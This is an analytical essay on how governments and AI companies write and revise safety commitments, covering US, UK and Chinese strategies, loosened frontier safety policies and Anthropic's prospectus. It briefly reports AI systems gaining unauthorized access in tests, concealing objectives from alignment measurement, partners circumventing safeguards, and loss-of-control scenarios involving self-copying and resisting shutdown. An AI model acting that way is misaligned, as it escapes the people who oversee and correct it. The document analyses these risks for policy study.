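The administration also gave safety research a prominent place. It wrote that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood," which makes their behavior hard to predict, and that the military can't make full use of systems whose behavior it can't predict. It therefore recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a program on interpretability, control and robustness, and that the next research plan prioritize the same subjects. A researcher worried about loss of control would want much of the same work, but a program meant to serve military use might stop once the systems are reliable enough for that use.

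The plan relies on the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for evaluation. CAISI would work with American developers to test their frontier models for national security risks, and would test foreign models for back doors and other malicious behavior. The plan also calls for testbeds, guidelines for agencies and at least two meetings a year to share methods. It sets no level of danger at which a test result would lead to a restriction.

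#### The instruction to NIST

The Action Plan's best-known edit is to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The plan instructs NIST to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation.

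The instruction narrows the range of harms that the government asks companies to consider, and people who worry about discrimination have good reason to see that as a loss. It has little to do with catastrophic risk and leaves the framework's passage on that subject unchanged. NIST wrote there that where catastrophic risks are present, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the risks can be sufficiently managed.

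The framework's stopping condition is clearer than anything in the three research plans or the Action Plan because it includes a trigger, an action and a condition for starting again. But it is advice to those who choose to use the framework, so it belongs at the lowest level of strength, with Anthropic's recommendations to the rest of the industry.

#### What the government had done a year later

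The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all 103 of the plan's recommendations against public evidence as of 27 August 2026. The government had produced a finished administrative output for seven, had partly implemented 54 and was still working on nine. The other 33 could not be verified publicly.

Evaluation was one of the stronger areas. CAISI had published assessments of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It had also published a preliminary assessment of a third, Kimi K3, with Britain's AI Security Institute. The Wilson Center could not tell how agencies used the findings.

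Follow-through on biosecurity was weaker. The Action Plan proposed requiring all institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. It called for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". This was one of the plan's firmest safety proposals, and it would have applied whether or not an attacker used AI. A year later, the audit found no new government-wide rules with the enforcement that the plan called for. The less strict 2024 rules, which rely on suppliers' attestations, still applied, so practice apparently had not become stricter.

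### American texts of 2026

In October 2026 the administration's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, still presented the 2025 plan as the national strategy. Several newer documents supplement it. In March the administration sent Congress a policy framework on child protection, data centers, censorship and the preemption of some state AI laws. The security strategy that The Next Web covered in August lists AI as one of 15 critical areas of technology.

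The most relevant addition is the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It opens by refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", then adds that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (2026) explains that companies can give the government access to frontier models for thirty days before public release, so officials can look for cybersecurity threats.

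Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance on the tech*, describes the order as a sharp change of direction. It was in one respect, since the government now wanted to see models before the public did, but the government did not give itself the power to block their release. Wang (2026), in *美发布新版人工智能行政令*, a commentary in the Chinese military press, notes that the order requires neither a license nor prior approval. If officials found something alarming during the review, they could warn the company and defenders of critical infrastructure, but the company could still release the model.

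Wang also writes that a draft reported in the media allowed 90 days, that some in the industry pressed for 14, and that the White House settled on 30. The article comes from a newspaper with an interest in how American policy looks, so its account of the bargaining deserves some caution. Its most interesting argument is that the scheme could become less voluntary in practice. The order tells agencies to develop classified tests that determine which models count as "covered", and customers might come to expect companies to have gone through the process. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) later reported that the administration had completed the arrangements for these previews.

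On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary, though the headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) quotes a description of it as morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding regulation. The audits could matter much more if they were legally required.

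The same day, Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which announces an era of "Super Intelligence". In 2016 a White House committee had used "super-intelligent" for a speculative machine that it thought should have little effect on policy, but by 2026 the White House was using "Super Intelligence" for AI in general. This change will make it harder to track warnings by searching for words, because future American documents may mention superintelligence often without containing any more warnings.

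### The United Kingdom

Britain warned about AGI in a national strategy before the United States used the phrase "existential risk" in one. In its *National AI Strategy* (2021), a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower", the UK's Conservative government said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence".

Along with the warning, the government said its Office for AI would coordinate work to assess long-term risks accurately, including by checking how much technical expertise the government had. Officials would monitor progress more closely and work with the security services to consider AI as a top-level security issue. The strategy also mentions powers under the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers block certain acquisitions. These powers apply to who may buy a company or its assets, not to what a developer may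 train.

The next major document, the March 2023 white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, came from the same party under a different prime minister. It covered how existing regulators should treat AI, so it followed up the strategy without revising it. It gave existential risk from AGI as an example of a low-probability, high-impact danger that a central team would monitor. The wording was less urgent than in 2021, but the risk was now part of a proposed system for assessing risks.

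Later that year, ahead of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, officials wrote about such dangers at much greater length. A UK Government research paper sets out five scenarios for AI in 2030 and argues that a model could be dangerous without being an AGI, because risk depends on what a model can do and how people use it. A government could therefore reasonably drop the term "AGI" from a policy document because it thought AGI was the wrong thing to watch for, even if it was taking the risks of capable models more seriously.

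The government's February 2024 response to comments on the white paper contains the closest thing to a failure condition in the British texts. The government would consider binding rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose systems if four conditions were met: existing safeguards were no longer adequate, it had identified targeted measures that would help, it doubted that companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and it had concluded that existing legal powers weren't enough. None of these conditions has a measurable threshold, and even if all were met, the government promised only to "consider" acting.

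Labour won the July 2024 election after promising in its manifesto binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 doesn't repeat the 2021 warning about non-aligned AGI. The government had asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to find ways to use AI for growth and better public services. He wrote the plan's fifty recommendations, which the government said it would take forward.

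The omission is weak evidence of Clifford's views, since he had helped organize the Bletchley summit as the previous prime minister's representative. He also recommended that the government keep supporting and expanding the AI Safety Institute, including its research on model testing and the foundations of safety. A month later ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. Like the US government, the British government narrowed its list of harms but kept the most catastrophic kinds of misuse.

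The institute's joint work with CAISI on Kimi K3 in 2026 shows that Britain was still testing frontier models after its headline plan no longer included the warning. Comparing the 2021 strategy with the 2025 plan can show what two governments chose to emphasize, but it doesn't show that the second government examined the risk from AGI and rejected it. The manifesto promise is better evidence of a retreat, because Labour made it and then published a plan without the promised rule six months after taking office.

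### China

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017. It set out three steps toward making China a world leader in AI by 2030. The risks it lists are disruption to employment, privacy, law and social ethics, and international relations. Officials had to give weight to these risks and ensure that AI developed in a "safe, reliable, and controllable" way. The plan also aimed for China to have initial AI laws and the ability to assess and control AI's safety by 2025.

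China's 2017 plan uses "controllable" to describe how the state wants AI to develop, alongside concerns about the economy and social stability. The plan has no scenario in which an AI system escapes human control, so the word could easily mislead a reader looking for early concern about that risk.

That loss-of-control scenario appears in the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which TC260, a national standards committee for cybersecurity, released in September 2024. The framework is a separate document rather than a revision of China's 2017 plan. A different body wrote it, and it is closer to NIST's risk framework than to a development strategy. The second edition, from September 2025, is a revision of the first and updates the same list of risks and measures under the same name.

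| Subject | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main groups of risk | Risks within the technology; risks from its use | Adds wider effects that follow from its use |
| Loss of control | A future system might gain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power over people | Scenario kept; new principle on preventing loss of control |
| Weapons | AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles | Loss of control over weapons knowledge becomes a risk under its own heading |
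| Open models | Not a prominent subject | Flaws can spread to later models, and criminals can adapt the models |
| Dependence on AI | Not a prominent subject | People may become addicted to or emotionally dependent on humanlike systems |

Version 1.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework puts loss of control at the end of its list of ethical risks and describes it partly in the language of science fiction, including self-awareness. A system wouldn't need self-awareness to be dangerous in this way, because it could acquire resources and resist shutdown without being conscious. Version 2.0 keeps the idea of self-awareness but strengthens the warning by making the prevention of loss of control one of the framework's principles.

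The measures are less specific than the warnings. Version 1.0 recommends emergency controls for AI in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas. It also suggests registering systems once their computing and reasoning abilities reach "a certain threshold", but gives no number. Version 2.0 adds principles for grading risks by how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is deployed. Neither version sets a level at which a developer must stop training a model.

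The framework is guidance, but the committee that released it also writes technical standards, so the framework's warnings may have more practical effect than those in an essay or a research plan. An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks and stronger safety oversight. The amendment gives these measures a basis in national law but, like the framework, sets no point at which development has to stop.

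The *AI Plus* initiative is a better Chinese counterpart to America's Action Plan than the framework is. The State Council announced it in August 2025, less than three weeks before version 2.0 of the framework. It aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services, with a target of more than 90 percent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2030. Comparing the framework with the Action Plan could suggest that China became more cautious in 2025 as the United States became less so, but comparing *AI Plus* with the Action Plan's safety passages could make the United States look more careful.

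### Stopping conditions outside the strategies

The strategies lack failure conditions partly because these governments mostly don't build frontier models. OpenAI can promise to halt its own training run, but a ministry would have to say when it will restrict other developers, and that commitment is credible only if the ministry has a legal power to restrict them and an agency willing to use it.

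Governments have set stopping conditions for AI uses they already controlled, such as those in their own agencies. In March 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies to stop using AI that affected people's safety or rights unless they put minimum safeguards in place by 1 December. The Trump administration replaced these rules with simpler ones in April 2025, but agencies must still discontinue a "high-impact" use of AI if they can't adequately reduce its risks. Both versions let officials grant waivers.

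The basic rule stayed in place after a hostile new government took office. But it covers uses such as decisions about benefits or medical care in government programs, so a company could train a very dangerous model without the rule applying.

China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, similarly require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. The requirement applies to companies, not just government agencies. But the trigger is unlawful output, so a model that avoids forbidden political statements could be very good at breaking into computer systems without triggering it.

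In June 2026, according to the Wilson Center, the US administration used an export control to temporarily limit foreigners' access to a frontier Anthropic model, after the company's partners had found ways around its safeguards. The government acted on evidence of a specific weakness, much as it might under an if-then commitment, but the Action Plan had given no threshold for restricting a model. Its export control proposals concern chips and the equipment to make them. Anthropic therefore could not have learned from the national strategy what would trigger the restriction, nor can its rivals tell from it whether the same weakness in their own models would lead to the same result.

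## Commercial pressure or learning: two explanations tested

Zhu found that when companies changed existing safety commitments, they loosened about three for every one they tightened. This may be because companies are giving up promises that could cost them money, or because they are correcting first drafts as they learn what works.

### What each explanation predicts

If commercial pressure drives revision, we would expect companies to loosen failure conditions that are about to constrain them, make edits close to model releases, and cite their rivals when explaining the changes. We would also expect them to keep or add promises that are easy to fulfil, such as publishing a report.

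If learning drives revision, changes should follow evidence that a commitment was badly calibrated, and the new text should fix that fault without giving up much else. Some commitments should also become stricter, because a first draft can be too lax as well as too strict.

These predictions overlap more than they seem to. A company often discovers a rule's flaws when it first has to apply it, which is also when the rule starts to cost money, so loosening at that moment fits both explanations. Learning also doesn't have to produce as many tightenings as loosenings. In 2023 the thresholds seemed far away, so companies gave up almost nothing by promising to pause, and they may have promised more than they had thought through. Honest corrections to such promises would mostly loosen them.

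### Nine loosenings and their timing

| Date | What loosened | Nearby launch or financing | Was the rule about to apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic doubles the interval between full rounds of tests | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a week later | Yes, Anthropic had just missed a deadline by three days |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define the next level's tests in advance | $3.5 billion funding round, early 2025 | Yes, it activated ASL-3 seven weeks later |
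| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI replaces a required rating for release with a judgment and adds a competitor clause | o3, the next day | Fairly soon, OpenAI first treated a model as High in July |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard | Claude Opus 4, eight days later | Yes, ASL-3 took effect with that model |
| August 2025 | xAI makes several promises optional | Grok Code Fast 1, a week later | No sign of it |
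| September 2025 | Google DeepMind removes numbers from its thresholds and lets rivals' safeguards count | Gemini 3 Pro, two months later | No sign of it |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops its unconditional pause | $380 billion valuation and first Mythos-class models, both that month | Not yet, by Anthropic's account |
| April 2026 | Meta allows the release of High models with safeguards | Muse Spark, at the same time | Not known |
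| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic makes its AI research threshold harder to reach | Filing to go public, October | Yes, METR found it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed it |

At least five of the nine edits came on the day of a launch or in the eight days before one. The more often companies launch models, the more likely this is to be a coincidence. If a company launches a model every 60 days, a random date has a 15 percent chance of falling in such a nine-day window, and the chance of five or more of the nine edits doing so is less than 1 percent. With a launch every 30 days, those chances rise to 30 percent and about 10 percent. The big developers launch something quite often, so 10 percent may be closer to the truth.

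Even these figures make the evidence look stronger than it is. The table has only nine edits, five of them Anthropic's, and they were chosen as prominent loosenings rather than at random. Something other than commercial pressure could also explain the timing. A company assesses a new model under its framework, so it makes sense to finish the new framework first.

The bigger problem for the commercial explanation is that companies also tightened some rules in the same editions. Meta published dozens of new commitments alongside Muse Spark, and OpenAI made its Critical threshold for cyberattacks easier to reach the day before it released o3. Launch dates may help explain when companies revise their frameworks, but they can't explain why some provisions got weaker while others got stronger.

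The last column shows that in four of the nine cases, all Anthropic's, the rule had just caused trouble or was about to apply. That fits the pressure explanation, but Anthropic also publishes more than most developers about where its models stand, so outsiders can spot this pattern more easily there than at xAI.

A timeline of edits also does not show when a company stretches or apparently ignores a rule without rewriting it, as with OpenAI's duty to halt work on Critical models and xAI's dishonesty limit.

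### Did the evidence come first?

Anthropic said early on that it would revise its policy as it learned. In May 2024, it wrote in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* that it expected "to learn a great deal" from applying the policy and planned to share its findings. When it issued version 2.0 five months later, it cited lessons from the past year. So learning is not just an excuse the company came up with afterward.

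OpenAI's change to how it checks safeguards passes the test well, because the old method was flawed and the new one addressed the flaw. But OpenAI also made its standard for release vaguer, which the flaw did not require. Anthropic's longer testing interval is also a mixed case, since its testers had needed more time, but far less than three extra months.

Learning explains the change to the insider rule less well. Anthropic argued that theft by insiders mattered less to the weapons scenarios than other routes did, but it could have made that argument when it wrote the standard. It didn't cite a test or an incident that had changed its mind.

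Version 3.0 is the hardest case to classify as learning or commercial pressure. The ambiguous biology results and the lack of government action were real discoveries, but the new policy also no longer requires a pause when the evidence of danger is clear and a careless rival is close behind.

### What Anthropic said about competition

In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that responsible scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". As Gallagher summarizes their reasoning, investors and suppliers of computing power pay for enormous training runs and won't tolerate promises that reduce their returns, so even a company founded for safety has to act like a profit maximizer to stay at the frontier.

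Nineteen months later, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pause. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026), the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation as reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

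Hermle and Leicht were right about the direction and largely right about the reason, but so far they have been wrong about the extent. Anthropic dropped its most demanding promise but kept the policy and added to it, and none of the seven companies that have revised a framework has abandoned it. The word "easily" is also doubtful, since Anthropic kept some form of the old pause commitment for 29 months and drew a lot of criticism for dropping it.

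The statement about competition is weaker evidence of commercial pressure than it seems. A company that feared for its revenue would cite its rivals, but so would one that sincerely believed a lone pause would do no good. *Two Anthropics* reports that Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026. The company therefore had a lot to lose, but that would be true whichever motive was the real one.

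The Pentagon was also pressuring Anthropic that week. Firstpost reported that the company faced a Friday deadline that put a $200 million defense contract at risk, and that a person familiar with the matter denied any connection with the new policy. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic that month after a fight over using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The dispute may count against a simple commercial explanation, because a company dropping every restriction that cost it money would presumably have given way on those uses too.

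Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and defended the rewrite, combines the two explanations in his account, in which the company learned that commercial pressure threatened honest testing. Gallagher reports him saying that the earlier policy had put the company under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked the abilities in question. Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. His account is a good argument against letting a company judge a rule that may cost it billions, but it doesn't follow that the rule had to be dropped, since Anthropic could have kept the pause and let an outsider decide when it applied.

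### How competitor clauses interact

One company's competitor clause can look harmless by itself. What matters is how several of them work together.

Suppose three companies measure their safeguards by the hours of skilled work an attacker needs to break them. Company A's take 100 hours, B's take 80 and C's take 50. Once a year, each company may lower its safeguards to the level of its laxest rival, and each one does.

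If everyone measures accurately, A and B drop to 50 in the first year. C stays at 50, since neither of its rivals is weaker. The decline then stops above zero, though everybody ends up at the level of the least careful company, which is a bad result.

Now suppose each company underestimates its rivals' safeguards by 10 percent, perhaps because it can't see those that work in the background. A and B think C is at 45 and drop to 45. The next year, each company sees a rival at 45, estimates it at 40.5 and drops to that. After five years all three are at about 30. None of them intended to be the least careful, and each believes it has only matched the others.

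| Rule (starting from 100, 80 and 50 hours) | Level of all three after five years |
|---|---|
| Match the laxest rival, with accurate measurement | 50 |
| Match the laxest rival, underestimating it by 10 percent | About 30 |
| Same error, but stay at least 5 hours above the rival's estimated level | 50 |
| Same error, but the law requires at least 60 hours | 60 |

The slide stops once the safety margin is as large as the error. With a 10 percent error, a 5-hour margin stops the slide at 50 hours, because 10 percent of 50 is 5. A 1-hour margin would eventually let everyone slide to 10 hours. OpenAI's clause requires the company to stay more protective than its rival but doesn't say by how much. Its requirement to "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done should reduce the error. DeepMind's provision has neither requirement, though it only allows the company to consider rivals' safeguards,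 not to match them automatically.

Only the legal minimum improves C's safeguards, and it also keeps a newcomer from weakening the other companies' safeguards. If a fourth company arrived with safeguards that took 20 hours to break, simple matching would pull the other three down to 20, but the law would require the newcomer to reach 60. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, by an early supporter of such policies, argues that voluntary policies are no substitute for regulation. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

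### Would a lone pause help?

The case for competitor clauses starts from the narrow gap between leading American companies, which Amodei writes are rarely more than a few months apart. If a careful company has a three-month lead, a six-week pause uses up half of it, and a six-month pause leaves the company three months behind. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it warned of this outcome, in which less careful developers set the pace.

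This argument depends on rivals carrying on as before. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, replies that anyone who builds superintelligence because others will build it anyway has an even greater duty to try to "change the circumstances". A competitor clause does little to change them, because rivals can expect their own carelessness to excuse everyone else's. A firm promise at least gives them someone to join. Mowshowitz made the related point about version 3.0 that withdrawing promises people had relied on makes later coordination between companies and governments harder.

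There is a little evidence that a company that slows down won't always do so alone. According to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026), OpenAI's leaders wrote that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model hours after Amodei announced a training delay on 30 November. This doesn't show that one delay caused the other, since OpenAI had its own safety incidents to deal with.

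### Amodei's answer to Calvin

Commercial pressure alone wouldn't lead companies to take expensive precautions that no rule demands, but Amodei says Anthropic has taken many. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 he listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. He was replying to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, who two days earlier had criticized the company's response to the backlash over its leaked draft of an AI safety bill.

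Calvin also listed nine items, which Mowshowitz (2026) sets beside Amodei's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Four concern expansion, including $500 billion in computing deals and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Two concern written policy: version 3.0, and a separate legal compliance framework that contains nothing binding about the company's internal use of models. The other three concern public statements and lobbying, including the draft bill. Amodei replied that the expansion was ordinary business, that the policy changes gave the company necessary flexibility, and that it could have handled the last three better.

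Amodei's list of costly decisions includes supporting California's SB 53 and export controls, the clash with the Pentagon, refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, and strict filters against biological weapons. Rivals sometimes use the filters as a selling point against Anthropic. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly but thinks that other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

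Only one item on the list, the delayed release of the Mythos models, has much to do with failure conditions. Anthropic had the models in February but gave access only to a small group of cyber defense partners until June, when stronger safeguards were ready. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote.

Anthropic also dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February, at about the time it began a long and expensive delay. Neither simple greed nor a lesson that delays are pointless explains this very well. A better explanation is that competition makes companies avoid binding themselves. A company that chooses to delay can decide how much to spend and stop when a rival gets too close. Keeping a promise to delay could ruin it, so it may drop the promise even if it is willing to spend a good deal on safety.

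The delay in November fits this explanation. Anthropic put off pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei attributed the decision to a higher standard of safety, not to any incident, and said the delay would continue if progress by January was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work.

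Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, eleven days after the company raised $81 billion in its stock market debut. One day's trading is weak evidence against Hermle and Leicht, who expected investors to enforce speed. Nolan notes that rumors of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated all weekend, which may have excited buyers more than the delay worried them. A six-week delay is also much shorter than an open-ended pause.

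Another of the November measures gives a rough idea of how much competition limits what a company will do alone. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic itself will try 14 days. The company calls the shorter wait an experiment, so caution about an untested rule may explain part of the gap. But it is asking for a legal wait four to six times as long as the one it will adopt while its rivals don't have to wait.

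### Revisions that tightened

Changes that made the rules stricter are the best evidence for learning, and some of them had practical consequences. OpenAI lowered its Critical threshold for cyberattacks in April 2025, and Astra reached the lowered threshold sixteen months later. Under the original definition, OpenAI could probably have said that Astra fell short. DeepMind's stronger security against insiders also costs money, as do the tests and reports that Meta added in 2026.

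But OpenAI lowered its threshold when no model was near it. Tightening a rule is easy when it won't apply soon. If companies were learning freely, they should sometimes tighten a rule that is about to restrict them, but clear examples are hard to find. Meta comes closest. As it launched Muse Spark, it made its thresholds easier to reach by replacing "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute", but in the same edition it dropped its instruction to staff not to release High models.

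## The intended reader: investors, regulators and the press

A company may describe the same danger differently to a shareholder, an official and a journalist. Some differences between its documents could therefore come from a change of reader rather than a change in what the company believes. The clearest evidence comes from texts that one company published close together for different readers, because it can't have learned much in between.

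### Why American investors get so many warnings

Companies that sell shares to the American public must list the investment's material risks in a prospectus, the document that offers the shares. Since 2005, most have also had to list them in their annual reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these rules, discourages companies from listing generic risks that would apply to any business.

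Warnings also protect the company that gives them. The US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbor for forecasts. If shareholders sue because a chief executive predicted that revenue would double and it didn't, the company can usually defeat the suit if it labeled the prediction as forward-looking and attached "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could prove it wrong. A warning that a chip shortage might delay new data centers could qualify, but a remark that results may vary probably wouldn't.

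The safe harbor doesn't cover initial public offerings, so Anthropic couldn't rely on it when it filed to go public in October 2026. But it had another reason to warn of risks, because a company is liable for material errors and omissions in its prospectus even if they are honest mistakes. A company's lawyers therefore have more to fear from leaving out a real risk than from including one that never materializes.

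Firm promises bring no such benefit. If a company tells investors that it will halt work on a dangerous model and then carries on, they can argue that it misled them. That argument is much weaker if the company said only that it "may" halt. Documents for investors are therefore likely to contain many warnings and few failure conditions.

Describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already occurred can mislead investors and expose a company to lawsuits. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had reported no material change in its risk factors after discovering a privacy flaw in its Google+ social network. Anthropic's lawyers seem to have taken this into account. The company's safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to a passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes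 90 pages to risk* (2026).

### Microsoft's growing paragraph

Microsoft's annual report for fiscal 2018 had a risk factor on AI. It warned that "AI algorithms may be flawed" and data could be biased, which might expose Microsoft to legal liability and damage its brand. Alphabet added a similar warning about ethical and legal challenges in February 2019.

By July 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, Microsoft had expanded its warning to investors. It now said that AI might produce offensive or illegal content, that poor development practices could "cause harm to individuals, customers, or society", and that new legislation was a risk. The warnings grew as Microsoft built AI into more of its products.

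However, six days before that report, Microsoft and six other companies had made voluntary commitments at the White House to test whether models make weapons easier to develop and whether models can copy themselves. Microsoft's AI risk factor mentioned neither danger. The two texts are too close together for the difference to be explained by anything Microsoft learned in between, but the SEC's rules might explain it, since a danger that worries a government may still seem too remote to affect the value of a share.

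### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, warns investors about catastrophe and has 69,800 words of risk factors. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Meta's filing had 15,600, but Meta went public in 2012. A more recent filing by Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, had 50,400, so Anthropic's section is only about 40 percent longer than that one.

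The filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", saying that "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company. Amodei has been more direct in public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that he has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Mowshowitz objected that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and concluded that Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Amodei's figure is a personal estimate, though, not a legal disclosure, and Anthropic's employees don't all agree on the odds.

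#### One risk, two readers

A fairer comparison takes one danger that Anthropic described to both audiences. Its models increasingly help build their successors, so a flaw in one could pass to the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a post for the general public, warned that such flaws might become more common and harder to understand "until we lose control of them", in a passage that Tom's Hardware quoted.

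The filing describes much the same process, in which flaws could end up "compounding across successive versions of Claude models" and be hard to detect or fix. The next sentence of the passage quoted in *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) warns investors that Anthropic's "ability to deploy the most advanced, capable, and useful AI models" could suffer, whereas the version for the public warns that people could lose control of AI.

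The form largely requires this, since a risk factor has to explain why the investment might lose value. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) criticizes the whole filing for presenting harms as possible costs to Anthropic without counting the harm its products could do to everyone else. But Anthropic does disclose the wider danger elsewhere in the filing, warning that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale".

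Investors also got some unusually concrete information. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It warned that its ability to measure its models' alignment may decline as the models get better at concealing their objectives. It said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

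The failure conditions are less specific, as the legal incentives would suggest. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes the release process in the filing, under which Anthropic decides case by case and its assessments "may" lead it to delay a release, restrict access or withhold a model. But Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had also become much less binding by then, so this is weak evidence that the company promises less when it writes for investors.

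#### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

Anthropic's statements about its AI research threshold are harder to attribute to one cause. In its August Risk Report, a public safety document, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). On 2 November it amended the prospectus to say that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that this wording was added a week after the original filing.

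Eight days later it told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner compared this statement with the more cautious documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 from the day before.

Anthropic may have learned more between August and November. It had little time to do so in the one day between the documentation and the prospectus, but those two documents have different purposes. The documentation covers one model, while a prospectus has to cover whatever investors would consider important about the company's future. A customer who read only the documentation would have missed that the company had crossed the threshold.

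### Are risk factors just boilerplate?

There is a good case for ignoring the risk factors in company filings. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed a material AI risk in 2025, up from 12 percent in 2023. Few of them can have discovered a new danger of their own in two years, and many presumably copied their peers or followed their lawyers' advice.

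Length is therefore a poor measure, but the text can still be informative. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured how often companies named particular people, places, dates and amounts in their risk factors, and found that share prices and trading reacted more strongly to the more specific ones. By that standard, Anthropic's filing is uneven. Its sentence about existential risk could appear almost unchanged in any AI company's prospectus, while its description of the four break-ins is specific to Anthropic.

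Readers can learn from changes in boilerplate even when the boilerplate itself tells them little. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) tested this in *Lazy Prices*, using American companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014. They scored how similar each report was to the same company's report from a year earlier and sorted the companies into five groups by score. They then calculated what an investor would have earned by buying shares in the companies that had changed their reports least and betting against those that had changed them most.

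Applied to whole reports, the strategy earned roughly a third to a little over half a percent a month more than standard risk models predict. Applied to the risk factors section alone, it earned up to 1.88 percent a month, or more than 22 percent a year. Most companies reused last year's wording when nothing was wrong, and those that changed it often had bad news to report. They also tended to have lower profits later and were more likely to go bankrupt.

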